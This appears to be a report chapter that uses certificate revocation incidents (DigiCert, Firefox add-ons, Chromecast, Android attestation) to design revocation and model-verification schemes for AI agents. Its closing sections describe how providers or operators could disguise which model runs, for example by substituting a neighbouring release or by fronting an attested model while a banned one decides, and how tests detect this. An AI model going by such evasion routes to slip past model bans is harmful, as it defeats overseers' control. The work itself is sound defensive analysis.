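DigiCert likewise said it would prioritize intermediates that outsiders controlled. Yet Microsoft controlled the four intermediates in the last row, and Sleevi had used one of them as an example of the danger. DigiCert waited to revoke them until Microsoft had reduced the number of active certificates to about 6,400. Disruption seems to have mattered more than risk in this case. WISeKey also missed the deadline, according to pfuentes in *WISeKey*.

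GlobalSign chose not to revoke one type of intermediate. These intermediates certified timestamps on signed documents, and revoking them would have invalidated every timestamp already issued. GlobalSign planned to destroy the keys instead, which prevents new signatures but leaves old ones valid. Revoking agents that sign contracts or payment orders could raise the same problem. A relying party would need to know whether a revocation cancels an agent's past signatures or only prevents new ones.

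### DigiCert in 2024

Before issuing a website certificate, DigiCert can ask the customer to prove control of a domain by adding a random value to the domain's public records (DigiCert, 2024). In one version of this test, the value has to begin with an underscore so that it can't match the name of a real subdomain. DigiCert had left out the underscore. A match was extremely unlikely even without it, but the rules gave DigiCert only 24 hours to revoke certificates issued after the faulty test.

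The mistake affected about 0.4% of the relevant domain checks, according to The Hacker News (2024). That came to 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that revoking them might temporarily disrupt websites and other services.

Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, gives the timeline in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| July 29, 22:36 | DigiCert tells customers it will revoke their certificates within 24 hours |
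| July 30, 19:01 | A court temporarily bars DigiCert from revoking the certificates of one customer, Alegeus Technologies |
| July 30, 19:52 | DigiCert extends the deadline for every customer to five days |
| August 3, 20:47 | DigiCert reports that it has revoked all 83,267 certificates |

The court order was one reason for the extension. DigiCert (2024) gave another in a status notice to customers, saying that some operators of critical infrastructure could not replace all their certificates in time without interrupting important services.

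DigiCert first tried to limit the extra time to customers with exceptional circumstances. It had not recorded which customers these were, because it had been refusing every request for a delay. Once it announced the extension, so many customers reported exceptional circumstances that its staff could not review them all. On August 1, DigiCert gave every customer who had not finished replacing their certificates until August 3. Rowley concedes in his report that most customers probably didn't qualify. If DigiCert had listed its critical customers before the emergency, it might have been able to revoke most of the certificates on time.

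Many customers also missed the warning, some because they thought the email was a phishing attempt and others because they did not log in to the system where DigiCert had posted a notice. One commenter argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates immediately and told customers afterwards. That would have met the deadline but caused the sudden interruptions that the infrastructure operators feared.

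The Chrome team accepted that customers faced difficulties and said it would not punish DigiCert for the delay alone. It had already warned that late revocation was becoming routine.

### Does a large class protect itself?

The three cases suggest that a class can become so large that nobody dares to revoke it. As a rough rule, immediate revocation is worthwhile if:

p × H > N × c

Here p is the chance that someone exploits the fault before its owner can deal with it in an orderly way, H is the harm the exploit would cause, N is the number of innocent agents in the class, and c is the harm done by stopping one of them without warning.

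Suppose exploitation would cause $100 million in harm and suddenly stopping an innocent agent costs $50. Stopping 20,000 innocent agents costs $1 million, so revocation is worthwhile if the chance of exploitation is above 1%. With a million innocent agents, the chance has to be above 50%. With three million, stopping them costs $150 million, so revocation is not worthwhile even if exploitation is certain.

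This calculation assumes that the harm stays the same as the class grows, which is reasonable if a few bad agents share an issuer with many good ones. But if every agent runs the same faulty model, a larger class also does more harm, so its size is a much weaker reason not to revoke it.

The danger in each of the web cases was small or uncertain, so they do not show what authorities would do in a grave emergency. Browser makers did distrust DigiNotar when attackers were using its false certificates, even though organizations then had to replace 58,000 certificates. A large revocation class therefore offers some protection against an obvious disaster. It protects less well against a fault that might turn out to be serious, and operators often have to decide whether to revoke before they know.

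If certificate authorities usually extend the deadline, customers also have little reason to pay for a system that can meet it. Eric Mill, who took part in the July 2020 discussion, observed that large organizations did not seem to expect short-notice revocations, even though there had already been several.

### Making replacement cheaper

The usual answer is to automate replacement, which reduces c in the formula above. If the cost of stopping each agent fell from $50 to $1, revoking a class with a million innocent members would be worthwhile once the chance of exploitation reached 1%, rather than 50%.

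After the 2020 bug, Let's Encrypt concluded that automatic renewal was not enough, because renewal software received no warning that a certificate was about to be revoked. It proposed a way to send that warning, which became ACME Renewal Information (ARI). With ARI, a website's software regularly checks with the certificate authority to find out when to renew. The authority normally gives a date near expiry, but before a mass revocation it can tell the software to renew immediately. Once the software has installed a new certificate, the authority can revoke the old one without interrupting the site. The IETF published ARI as a standard in June 2025.

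The two cases suggest that automation helps, but the evidence is incomplete. Let's Encrypt's customers rely heavily on automation and replaced more than 1.7 million certificates in under 48 hours, while most of DigiCert's customers could not replace a much smaller number in 24 hours. DigiCert blamed this mainly on a lack of automation. But some of its automated customers also missed the deadline, and over a million of Let's Encrypt's certificates still had not been replaced after five days. Neither case tested ARI, which did not exist in 2020 and which DigiCert had not yet adopted in 2024. The Chrome team described ARI's uptake at that time as limited.

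DigiCert listed only one remedy, which was to add ARI, with a target date of December 15, 2024. Commenters pointed out that this would not help customers who replaced certificates by hand.

Since then, version 3.0 of Mozilla's root store policy, which took effect in March 2025, has required authorities to maintain and test plans for mass revocation. A similar rule from the CA/Browser Forum, the group of authorities and browser makers that writes the Baseline Requirements, took effect in December 2025. An annual exercise can reveal missing contact details or slow software, but it can't show whether an authority would go through with a real revocation, because the exercise puts no working site at risk.

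Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage when an authority does not revoke faulty certificates. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, the maximum lifetime of a new web certificate fell to 200 days on March 15, 2026, and will fall to 100 days a year later and eventually to 47. Once the 47-day limit applies, an authority that lets faulty certificates expire, as Let's Encrypt did with some of its own, will have to wait at most 47 days.

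GlobalSign also decided to replace its website intermediates more often, every six months in 2021 and every three months in 2022. If an authority issues 100,000 one-year certificates a month, revoking an intermediate it used for a full year disables 1.2 million certificates, while revoking one it used for three months disables 300,000.

Some revocations may be avoidable. In the DigiCert discussion, Ryan Dickson of Chrome suggested that a certificate authority could confirm control of a domain in several independent ways before issuing a certificate. If one method later proved faulty, the others would still support the certificate. Similarly, an agent's certificate could rest on both an auditor's test and hardware attestation, so that a mistake in one would not force the issuer to revoke the certificate.

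New certificates do not help if the model itself is dangerous. Operators can prepare for that case by testing a substitute model on the same work in advance.

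## One certificate, one platform: Facebook, GlobalSign, Firefox and Chromecast

Let's Encrypt and DigiCert found their faults before any website stopped working, so they had time to weigh the harm of revoking against the harm of waiting. In four other cases, one certificate became invalid, or appeared to, and a whole class of apps, websites or devices stopped working with almost no warning. Apple disabled Facebook's internal apps on purpose in 2019. GlobalSign in 2016, Mozilla in 2019 and Google in 2025 each disabled a class by mistake, though nothing in it was at fault.

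### Facebook: one research app and every internal app

An iPhone normally runs only apps that Apple has reviewed for its App Store. Apple lets companies in its Enterprise Developer Program skip this review for apps they sign themselves and give to their own employees. Facebook used the program to give the public an app called Facebook Research. The app collected data from users who were paid, some as young as 13, according to TidBITS's *Apple Shuts Down Facebook's Internal Apps Due to Flagrant Policy Violations* (2019).

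MacRumors' *Apple Shut Down All of Facebook's Internal Apps When Revoking Enterprise Certificate* (2019) reports that on January 30, 2019, Apple revoked the certificate Facebook needed to run all its internal apps. Employees could no longer open the apps they used to arrange transport, order lunch and test new versions of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. According to MobileSyrup (2019), Facebook vice president Pedro Canahuati told them in a memo to download the public versions of the company's apps instead. The transport and lunch apps presumably had no public version.

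The next day, Apple also revoked Google's certificate over a similar research app, Screenwise Meter, and Google's internal apps stopped working too. Apple had restored both companies' certificates by the end of January 31, California time. Facebook's outage lasted less than two days, and Google's lasted only hours.

Apple could act this quickly because, like Salesforce, it controlled both the credentials and the software that checked them. The class it disabled was defined by operator and consisted of everything that one company had signed for internal use.

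A separate certificate for the research app would have let Apple stop that app without stopping the lunch app. Apple would probably have revoked all of Facebook's certificates anyway, since TidBITS describes the revocation as a punishment and Canahuati's memo refers to Facebook's "certificates" in the plural. Dividing agents among several issuers limits collateral shutdown only if the organization above those issuers wants to limit it. Collateral shutdown also gave Apple leverage, because Facebook had a strong reason to settle quickly. A platform that issued agents' credentials could put the same pressure on a customer in a commercial dispute.

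### GlobalSign: wrong answers that outlived the repair

GlobalSign had linked some of its roots with cross-certificates so that more devices would accept its customers' certificates. In October 2016 it was removing some of these links. It revoked one cross-certificate around October 7 and added it to a revocation list, according to Fastly (2016), a content delivery company. This caused no problems until October 13, when GlobalSign's OCSP server began sending status information affected by the revocation, and some browsers treated several valid intermediate certificates as revoked.

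Suppose an older root had cross-signed the root above Alder and Birch. Revoking that cross-certificate should invalidate only the path through the older root. The bank trusts the newer root directly, so all six agents should still pass. In GlobalSign's case, some browsers behaved as if the newer root had revoked Alder and Birch themselves.

GlobalSign blamed the browsers, saying in a statement reproduced in SSL247's *Troubleshooting GlobalSign Issue Oct 2016* that some had "incorrectly inferred" the revocations. Fastly blamed a technical error at GlobalSign, whose server had returned inaccurate answers for several intermediates. Fastly's explanation seems more likely, because a browser checks one serial number at a time and would normally reject a valid intermediate only if it received a wrong answer. A cross-certificate has the same name and key as another certificate, so a server that recorded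 its revocation against the key could wrongly report every certificate signed with that key as revoked.

GlobalSign corrected its server but could not recall the signed responses that browsers and web servers had already stored, which took up to four days to expire. A browser that received a wrong response on October 13 could keep rejecting a site until October 17, while a browser that first checked the site's certificate after the correction accepted it. GlobalSign told users how to clear the stored responses.

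The failure would have been milder if the server had gone offline, since most browsers accept a certificate when they can't check its status. They treat a "revoked" response much more strictly. On the day of the failure, Mathews (2016) warned other network operators in *GlobalSign SSL certificate incorrectly showing "revoked"* that users of most browsers could not bypass the error.

Dark Reading (2016) wrote that browsers might be rejecting thousands of websites, but Fastly saw no notable fall in its customers' traffic and thought only a small number of users had received wrong answers. Both accounts can be right, since a site could be unreachable for a few visitors and work normally for everyone else.

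The formula for the worst-case delay of a revocation also applies to correcting a mistaken one. If a bank stores each status answer for 60 seconds, it accepts the agents again about a minute after the issuer corrects its server, but recovery can take four days if the bank stores answers for that long.

GlobalSign also offered its customers an alternative intermediate under a root that the error had not affected (TechCentral.ie's *GlobalSign cert revocation error leaves websites inaccessible*). No browser had stored a wrong answer about this intermediate, so a site that switched to it could work for every visitor immediately. But each site's owner had to obtain and install a new certificate, and an owner who took several days to do so would have gained nothing.

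### Firefox: 15,000 add-ons under one intermediate

Add-ons are small programs that add features such as ad blocking to a browser. Firefox runs an add-on only if its signature leads through a chain of certificates to Mozilla's root certificate. In 2019, more than 15,000 add-ons each had their own certificate, but nearly all depended on the same intermediate certificate. It expired just after 01:00 UTC on May 4, according to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019).

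The add-ons stopped at different times for different users, because each copy of Firefox rechecks them only about once every 24 hours, on its own schedule. If the checks were spread evenly over the day, about a quarter of users would have lost their add-ons after six hours and half after twelve. To protect users whose browsers had not yet rechecked, Mozilla quickly sent out a temporary change that made Firefox skip the check.

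#### The repair

Mozilla could not simply re-sign every add-on, because its signing service was too slow to process so many at once and users would have had to update some of them by hand. Instead, it created a new intermediate certificate for the existing key. Firefox tries every chain it can build from the certificates it has, so once it had the new one, it accepted the existing add-ons unchanged. The same repair would restore Alder's agents after a mistaken revocation.

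Mozilla delivered the certificate through Studies, a system for running experiments in users' browsers. Studies works by installing a special add-on. Mozilla signed this one under the new certificate, so it was valid even though ordinary add-ons were not.

The repair was ready at 2:44 a.m. in California, less than nine hours after the failure began. Mozilla spent much of that time making the certificate. It keeps its root key offline, and an engineer had to drive to where the key was stored. The team then made several unsuitable certificates, each of which took an hour or two to test. The team had also switched off the signing service to prevent further damage, so it had to find another way to sign the repair.

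Firefox checks for new studies every six hours, and most users had the repair 6 to 12 hours after its release. It could not reach several groups:

- people who had turned off Studies or telemetry, the reports that Firefox sends to Mozilla about its use
- users of Firefox for Android, which did not have Studies
- users of some versions of Firefox that other organizations had repackaged
- people on networks that intercept encrypted traffic, because Firefox refuses to install add-ons over such connections
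- users of very old versions.

Eric Rescorla, then Firefox's chief technology officer, had turned off Studies on his own computer. Mozilla used a new browser release to reach most people who had turned off Studies, and it published repairs that users of versions 47 to 60 could install by hand. In total it issued eight versions of the repair add-on and six browser releases, partly to correct faults in earlier repairs, according to Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019). Some people lost data stored by their add-ons. Others had turned on telemetry to get the repair, and Mozilla then had to delete data it had not wanted to collect.

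#### A known expiry date

Saint-Andre and Miller (2019) explain in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* that the teams running Mozilla's signing service knew the intermediate certificate was about to expire and had already generated a replacement. They saw no urgency because they believed that Firefox ignored expiry dates on signing certificates. Mozilla had stopped Firefox from checking the expiry dates of add-ons' own certificates after an earlier outage, but Firefox still checked the intermediate certificate's. The testers did not know that they needed to test with an expired intermediate certificate.

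A calendar reminder would therefore not have prevented the outage. Setting a test computer's clock forward by a month would have revealed the problem, and Saint-Andre and Miller recommend such tests.

### Chromecast: an issuer for particular models

A Chromecast plays video or music from a phone on a television or speaker. It has a certificate that proves to Google's apps that it is a genuine Chromecast. The second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio, both from 2015, depended on an intermediate certificate called Chromecast ICA 3, which was valid from March 12, 2015 to March 9, 2025, according to Cybersecurity News.

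When it expired, Google's apps reported these devices as untrusted and stopped communicating with them. The devices still worked and could connect to the internet. Android Authority's *Here's how you can fix Chromecast authentication errors before Google does* (2025) explains that first-generation Chromecasts kept working because their intermediate certificate lasts 20 years. The third-generation and Ultra models also appeared unaffected, according to Tom's Guide's *Google has a fix for broken Chromecasts*.

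Of the four cases, Chromecast is the closest to a hierarchy that gives each AI model its own issuer. The expiry of one certificate disabled two products worldwide and spared similar products from the same company. But Google also makes the main apps that check the certificates, so the rejection was nearly universal. An expired issuer for Xenon 2 would probably not be rejected as widely.

Google's engineers may not have expected the expiry date to matter, for much the same reason as Mozilla's. Android Authority reports that until 2016, Chromium's code for verifying these certificates ignored expiry dates. Whoever issued a ten-year intermediate certificate in 2015 could have believed it would never stop working. The code began enforcing expiry dates about a year later.

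The dates below come mainly from a notice that Google (2025) updated during the outage.

| Date in March 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | The intermediate expires |
| 10 | Google acknowledges the problem |
| 11 | Google says it has found the cause and repeats its advice not to factory-reset the devices |
| 13 | Google begins sending repaired software to devices that are online |
| 14 | Google expects the repair to reach all of them that day |
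| 17 | Google declares the problem fixed, except on devices whose owners have reset them |
| 20 | An app update that lets owners set up reset devices reaches everyone |

The repair moved the devices to a new certificate authority that expires in 2045 (Gülen, 2025, *Your Chromecast might work again*). It used the devices' own update system, which did not depend on the apps that were rejecting them.

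A Chromecast that had been reset couldn't get online to download the replacement for its expired intermediate certificate. Resetting erases the home's Wi-Fi password, so the device needs the Google Home app to reconnect, but the app rejected the expired certificate. Some owners got around this by setting their phone's date to before March 9, which made the app treat the certificate as valid. One reported that the Chromecast then connected and updated itself. Google had to change the app for everyone else.

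Google does not seem to have said how many devices failed. On its forum, a person who provided technical support to hotels counted thousands in hotels alone. Several owners suspected that Google had disabled the devices to sell a newer, more expensive one, but Google denied this.

Owners faced the same uncertainty in 2026. Google had listed most older Chromecasts as unsupported when an unrelated fault in the Home app stopped people from setting some of them up. *Google finally brings some relief to older Chromecast owners* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that owners could not tell whether this was a fault or the end of support until Google fixed the app. People running AI agents would have the same difficulty if a developer's issuer expired soon after the developer announced it was retiring a model. A signed notice giving the reason for each shutdown would help, as it would with heartbeat credential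 outages.

### How quickly each class failed and recovered

| | Facebook | GlobalSign | Firefox | Chromecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Apple revoked a certificate | Wrong status answers | Intermediate expired | Intermediate expired |
| What the class had in common | One company's internal apps | Certain GlobalSign intermediates | One intermediate for nearly all add-ons | Two device models |
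| Innocent members | All but one app | All | All | All |
| Time to fail | Same day | At a browser's next status check | Up to about 24 hours | At the next connection |
| Time to recover | Less than two days | Up to four days after the correction | Within a day for most, longer for others | 5 to 8 days, or up to 11 after a reset |

"Innocent" here means that the member did not contribute to the shutdown. Some Firefox add-ons may have had faults, but these were unrelated to the certificate.

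Recovery took longer than failure in most of these cases. A relying party can reject a whole class after one change in a certificate's status, but recovery may require a new certificate, tested software and an update on every device. An estimate of the harm from a mistaken revocation should therefore include both the time to correct the mistake and the time to restore the last agents.

### Finding expiry dates that matter

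The Firefox and Chromecast failures suggest that an issuer should test expiry dates as well as record them. For agents, the issuer would set the clock forward in copies of the software that banks and tool servers use, since its own software may treat dates differently.

A simpler safeguard is to make an issuer refuse to sign any certificate that outlasts its own. According to an anonymous commenter on Google's forum, the Chromecasts' individual certificates lasted 20 years, but the intermediate certificate above them lasted ten. If so, this rule would have exposed the mismatch in 2015, while the devices were still in the factory.

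Regular renewal also helps engineers stay in practice, but it creates more chances for mistakes. If 1,000 organizations used two-year intermediate certificates, as APKI allows, they would make a total of 500 renewals a year. If one renewal in 500 failed, about one organization a year would accidentally disable all its agents.

Relying parties could make these failures less disruptive by accepting an expired intermediate for a few extra days while warning its owner, provided they could still get a current revocation list that did not include it. They should not do this with short-lived agent certificates, because an issuer may have refused to renew one because the agent is dangerous, and extra time would weaken the revocation.

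### Preparing a standby issuer

Mozilla had to create and test its replacement certificate during the outage. The operator of the root above Alder could instead sign, test and store a spare certificate for Alder's existing key in advance. If Alder's certificate expired or someone revoked it by mistake, the operator could release the spare within minutes, and none of Alder's agents would need a new certificate.

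If a thief has copied Alder's key, the standby has to be a separate issuer with its own key, preferably under another root, like the one GlobalSign offered. It also has to sign new certificates quickly. At 100 signatures a second, replacing a million agents' certificates would take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, even if every agent asked immediately. If the class is a model, the standby also needs a reliable way to confirm which agents run that model.

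A standby certificate can also defeat a justified revocation. If Alder's agents already had it, they could present it as soon as the root revoked the first one, much as they could use a path through a second root. The people with the authority to revoke Alder should therefore keep the standby and release it only after confirming that the shutdown was a mistake. A standby would not have helped Facebook, because Apple had meant to disable the apps and controlled every way to restore them.

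### A repair channel outside the class

Agents with short-lived certificates can get stuck in the same way as a reset Chromecast. If A1 identifies itself to its renewal server with its current certificate, and the server checks the whole chain, the server will reject A1's request once Alder's certificate has expired. A1 then cannot obtain the new chain it needs, and neither can any other agent under Alder.

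The server could instead accept a recovery key that belongs to the agent's operator and does not depend on Alder. This key should only let the operator collect replacement certificates, so a thief could not use it to deal with a bank. After a deliberate revocation, the server would have to refuse the recovery key too, until someone confirmed that the agent was safe to restore.

The people and programs that carry out the repair also need to be outside the class. If Alder used agents on its own platform to test and distribute new certificates, revoking Alder would stop those agents too. Mozilla came close to this problem when it switched off the signing service it needed for the repair.

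The channel also has to reach every relying party or agent, including those whose owners have declined optional services. After the Firefox outage, Mozilla planned a fast way to send urgent repairs to every user who had automatic updates turned on, without requiring them to take part in studies or share data. An agent platform could similarly keep emergency certificate updates separate from usage reports, so a customer who turns off the reports still receives the updates.

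Operators may make recovery harder while they wait for a repair. Many Chromecast owners reset their devices, a normal response to a fault, and some complained that Google had told them to do so in its troubleshooting advice. An operator whose agents fail may likewise delete and recreate them, losing keys or records of unfinished work. The issuer should therefore use its first notice about a shutdown to tell operators what not to change, even if it does not yet know the cause.

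## Device attestation: revoking by manufacturing batch and by software version

The certificate in a Chromecast shows only that the device is genuine. Many phones and servers can also prove what software they are running, through a process known as attestation. Before a bank accepts a payment from a phone, for example, it can check that nobody has tampered with the phone:

1. The bank sends the phone a fresh random number.
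2. Protected hardware in the phone writes a statement that contains this number and describes the phone's software.
3. The hardware signs the statement with an attestation key.
4. The bank checks the signature and the certificates above the key. On most Android phones, this chain ends at a root belonging to Google.

According to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, the statement records whether the phone started with approved software and how recent its security updates are. A bank can therefore refuse a group of phones because they share an attestation key or run the same outdated software. Owners can update their software, but they can't replace a key the manufacturer installed.

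### Android: one key for 100,000 phones

Google has required attestation since Android 8.0 (2017). *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) explains that manufacturers had to install a batch key from Google in each phone. Apps could have used a key unique to one phone to track its owner, so the Android Open Source Project's *9.11. Keys and Credentials* told manufacturers to share each key among many phones, and suggested 100,000 units of one product. A manufacturer that made 300,000 units could use three keys, while one that made 40,000 would put the same key in all of them.

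Some of these keys leaked. Manufacturers normally encrypt the file containing a key so that only the intended phone can read it. But some sold phones with an unencrypted version meant for testing, according to *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide from the Austrian security company A-SIT Plus. Anyone who extracted that file could load the key into a modified phone and make it pass as an unmodified one.

Google publishes a list of revoked keys, which relying parties should check. Adding a shared key to the list makes every phone in its batch fail attestation. If the key leaked from one phone in a batch of 100,000, up to 99,999 other owners lose access to services that require attestation, and resetting or updating their phones does not restore it. The list gives a reason for each revocation but has no field for the number of phones affected.

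Revoking a leaked key may do more harm than the leak itself. A-SIT Plus considers leaked keys a poor tool for large-scale fraud, because criminals would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys and phishing is cheaper. The keys are more useful to people who modify their own phones and want to keep using banking apps. *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* says Google usually revokes a leaked key within several days, but the number of phones affected can change the timing. Web certificate authorities have also hesitated to revoke large classes of certificates, though few have written that hesitation into their policies.

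### Keys issued after the phone is sold

Google's replacement for batch keys keeps the attestation keys out of the factory. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, describes how it works:

1. Each phone creates a permanent key pair, and the manufacturer sends Google only the public key.
2. When the phone first goes online, it creates a set of attestation keys and requests certificates for them. It signs the request with its permanent private key.
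3. Google checks the request and issues certificates that last up to two months.
4. Android gives each app a different attestation key, and the phone requests more when they expire or run out.

If one of these keys leaks, Google can revoke it without affecting other phones. Google can also refuse certificates to phones with a known software flaw and start issuing them again after an update. With a factory key, the owner could have lost attestation permanently because of the same flaw. But refusing to renew takes effect slowly, since a phone may already hold certificates valid for another two months, so Google still needs its revocation list for emergencies.

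Google planned to make the new system compulsory with Android 13, but it ended support for factory keys later, starting with phones that launch with Android 16, released in 2025. Older phones will keep their batch keys for years. Many of the certificates for these keys have expired, but Google advises relying parties to accept them unless they appear on the revocation list. A bank that rejected all expired certificates would reject older phones that had nothing wrong with them.

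The change also means that systems can reject newer phones by mistake. On April 10, 2026, phones with remotely issued keys moved to a new Google root. Bayton, a website about managing Android devices, warns that any system that has not added the new root will now reject most modern Android phones but still accept phones with factory keys.

### Intel SGX: refusing a machine until it updates

SGX is a feature of some Intel processors that runs programs in protected areas of memory called enclaves. Each processor computes its keys from a secret set at the factory and a security version number. Intel raises this number when it fixes a security flaw in the microcode, the processor's internal software.

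A processor can compute the keys for earlier versions but not for later ones. After an update from version 4 to version 5, it can therefore still read data it stored before the update, but a thief who steals the keys of a machine still at version 4 can't use them to impersonate an updated one.

In August 2018, researchers disclosed an attack called Foreshadow that could read the contents of enclaves. They used it to extract a machine's attestation key, which let them sign false statements about software that was not running in an enclave at all. Intel's signatures showed only that the signer belonged to a large group of processors, again for privacy, so a relying party could not tell which machine had produced a false statement. The recovery worked like this:

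1. Intel released new microcode that countered the attack and raised the security version.
2. The owner installed it, and the processor computed keys for the new version.
3. The machine used those keys to prove to Intel that it had updated, and received a new attestation key.
4. Intel's verification service reported machines that still used the old version as out of date. Each relying party decided whether to refuse them.

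Some updated machines still got a warning until their owners turned off hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a processor core. But an honest owner could regain full trust without buying new hardware. Intel could distrust all the old keys and let owners replace them, so it did not have to know which machines an attacker had already compromised.

This works only while the manufacturer provides updates. Google stopped updating the Pixel 4 in October 2022. Since May 2025, its strongest attestation result for phones on Android 13 or later has required a security update from the past year, which a Pixel 4 can never have.

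PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in February that owners of unmodified Pixel 4 phones had lost contactless payments and that resetting the phones did not help. A support agent reportedly said that 17,000 people were affected and that there was no fix. According to a volunteer on Google's forum, Google had found severe security problems and revoked the phones' trust. Google has not confirmed this, but the phones reportedly failed every attestation check. That seems to fit revocation better than the update rule, which should have made them fail only the strongest check. Under either explanation, the owners could not remove their phones from the affected class.

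Google advises apps to offer an alternative when a phone can't get the strongest result. In *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, Google also predicted that requiring hardware evidence of an approved start-up would reduce passing responses by about 0.4%. An issuer of agent certificates could publish a similar estimate before raising the minimum version.

### A security version for AI models

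Suppose Xenon gave each release of Xenon 2 a security version and raised it from 1 to 2 after repairing a dangerous fault. A bank could then accept only security version 2 or later. Operators that installed the repair would get new certificates, and the others would lose access until they installed it.

Updating a model takes more work than updating microcode, because the operator has to check that its agent still does its job. The operator also needs a repaired version to move to. If Xenon retired Xenon 2 without repairing it, the model's users would be in the same position as the Pixel owners.

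The greater difficulty is proving which model an agent uses. An SGX processor computes its keys from its own version, so it can't produce the keys for a later one. A model has no such key, so an issuer has to find out which model the agent actually uses before certifying that it runs the repaired Xenon 2. APKI's weakest level of evidence requires only the operator's statement.

### Testing which model answers

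Researchers have mostly studied this problem for customers who pay for one model and suspect that the provider is giving them a cheaper one. The simplest test is to ask the model for its name. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) defeated that test in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* by adding a hidden instruction telling other companies' models that they were Meta's LLaMA.

They also trained classifiers to distinguish a model's writing from that of a quantized copy, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. With 10,000 answers from each version, the classifiers were right only 49% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. Earlier research had reached about 98% when the models were unrelated. When the provider used the quantized copy for only a fifth of requests, a statistical comparison of whole sets of answers detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is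 also how often it would wrongly flag an honest provider.

A newer test does much better. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run their own copy of the claimed model and measure how surprising it finds each answer from the provider:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

For each word or word fragment in the answer, s is its surprise under the claimed model, H is the average surprise expected at that point under the same model, and σ² is the variance. An answer from the claimed model should score near zero, and a score above 3 is suspicious.

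Honest providers use different settings, and some settings make every answer more or less surprising. The test therefore first adjusts the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, until the scores balance around zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. In the test with short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, it flagged a provider if more than seven of 200 answers scored above 3.

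The table shows how often the test caught a provider that used another model for one request in ten:

| Model that replaced Qwen3.8-27B | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model in the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

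An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time across 26 services offering Qwen or Google's Gemma, and less than 1% of the time for most of them.

These results are less encouraging for enforcing a ban, because an operator trying to keep Xenon 2 would probably claim to run Xenon 1 or the repaired version, and neighboring releases were the hardest to tell apart. When the previous release from the developer's platform gave a quarter of the long answers, the test caught it only 7% of the time. An operator keeping Xenon 2 would use it for every request, which should make it easier to catch.

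Agent platforms would also cause false positives because they routinely give models their own instructions. One provider in the study documented that it did this. The test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, even though it was not known to have substituted anything. Repeating the audit would not correct this error, because the cause is the same every time. An issuer should therefore treat a failed test as a reason to investigate rather than revoke a platform's certificates automatically.

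A bank could not easily run such a test, because the test requires 200 of the model's raw answers and a copy of the claimed model, and the bank sees only the agent's payment requests. If the model's weights are secret, only the developer or an auditor the developer trusts could run it.

#### Replaying an agent's work

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes certificates that name an agent's model provider, model and version. An auditor would check them by running some of the agent's recorded requests again on the declared model and comparing the answers. If n randomly chosen answers all match, the share that would not match is probably no higher than:

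ε = 1 − α^(1/n)

Here α is the accepted chance of being wrong. With α at 5%, 59 matching answers put an upper bound of about 5% on the share, and 299 lower that bound to about 1%. The operator must not be able to choose which requests to record, or it could leave out those the banned model answered.

A model does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold difference in how consistently they repeated their answers. Cai and colleagues turned off random word choice and sent 100 prompts to several providers, and no answer exactly matched the one from their own copy of the model. Auditors therefore have to allow some differences, so a closely related model could pass.

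### Attesting the model in secure hardware

Secure hardware can provide more direct evidence. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a protected area and sign a statement of what is running there. The statement can include a hash of the model's weights, which a relying party compares with the hash the developer published. The provider can't make a different model produce the same hash.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost for a small model, Llama 3 8B, on one Nvidia H100 chip:

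| | Ordinary server | Protected server | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per second, one request at a time | 117 tokens | 99 tokens | 15% less |
| Output per second, 64 requests at once | 971 tokens | 943 tokens | 3% less |
| Wait for the first token, one request at a time | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for the first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |

Tokens here are words or word fragments. Busy providers would lose little output, although a model spread over many chips might cost more to protect.

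The bank also needs to know that the attested model is the one directing the agent. An operator could run an approved model in secure hardware while a banned model makes the decisions. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that the server sign every answer with a key tied to its copy of the model. The signature proves which copy produced the answer, but not that the agent followed it.

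A stronger arrangement would also put the agent's program and its credential key in protected hardware. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for agents' keys, and only the highest requires hardware that also isolates the agent's code. At the next level down, typical of a laptop, the hardware protects the key but does not show what software is using it. Ganesan has not yet built the full design.

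Hardware evidence would create another class of agents that could be revoked together. If researchers found a flaw like Foreshadow in a type of chip used for attestation, relying parties might refuse every agent running on that type of chip until the chip's owner updated it, even though the AI models were sound. Issuers could limit the damage by accepting evidence from more than one chipmaker.

### Fine-tuned and quantized copies

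Changing a single weight changes a model's hash. A ban on the hash of Xenon 2 would therefore miss every quantized copy, although most would probably have the same fault. It would also miss fine-tuned copies, which customers have trained further on their own data. Fine-tuning might remove the fault, leave it unchanged or add a new one.

Sharif would require a signed record for each quantized copy that gives the hash of the original and the error introduced in each layer. A relying party could then ban Xenon 2 together with everything derived from it. But the chain has no separate record for fine-tuning, so an issuer would have to add one. This table compares three possible bans:

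| Copy | Ban on the exact weights | Ban on the model and its derivatives | Ban on the whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon 2 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Xenon 2, quantized | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| Xenon 2, fine-tuned by an insurer | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| Xenon 2, repaired by further training | Accepted | Refused unless exempt | Refused |
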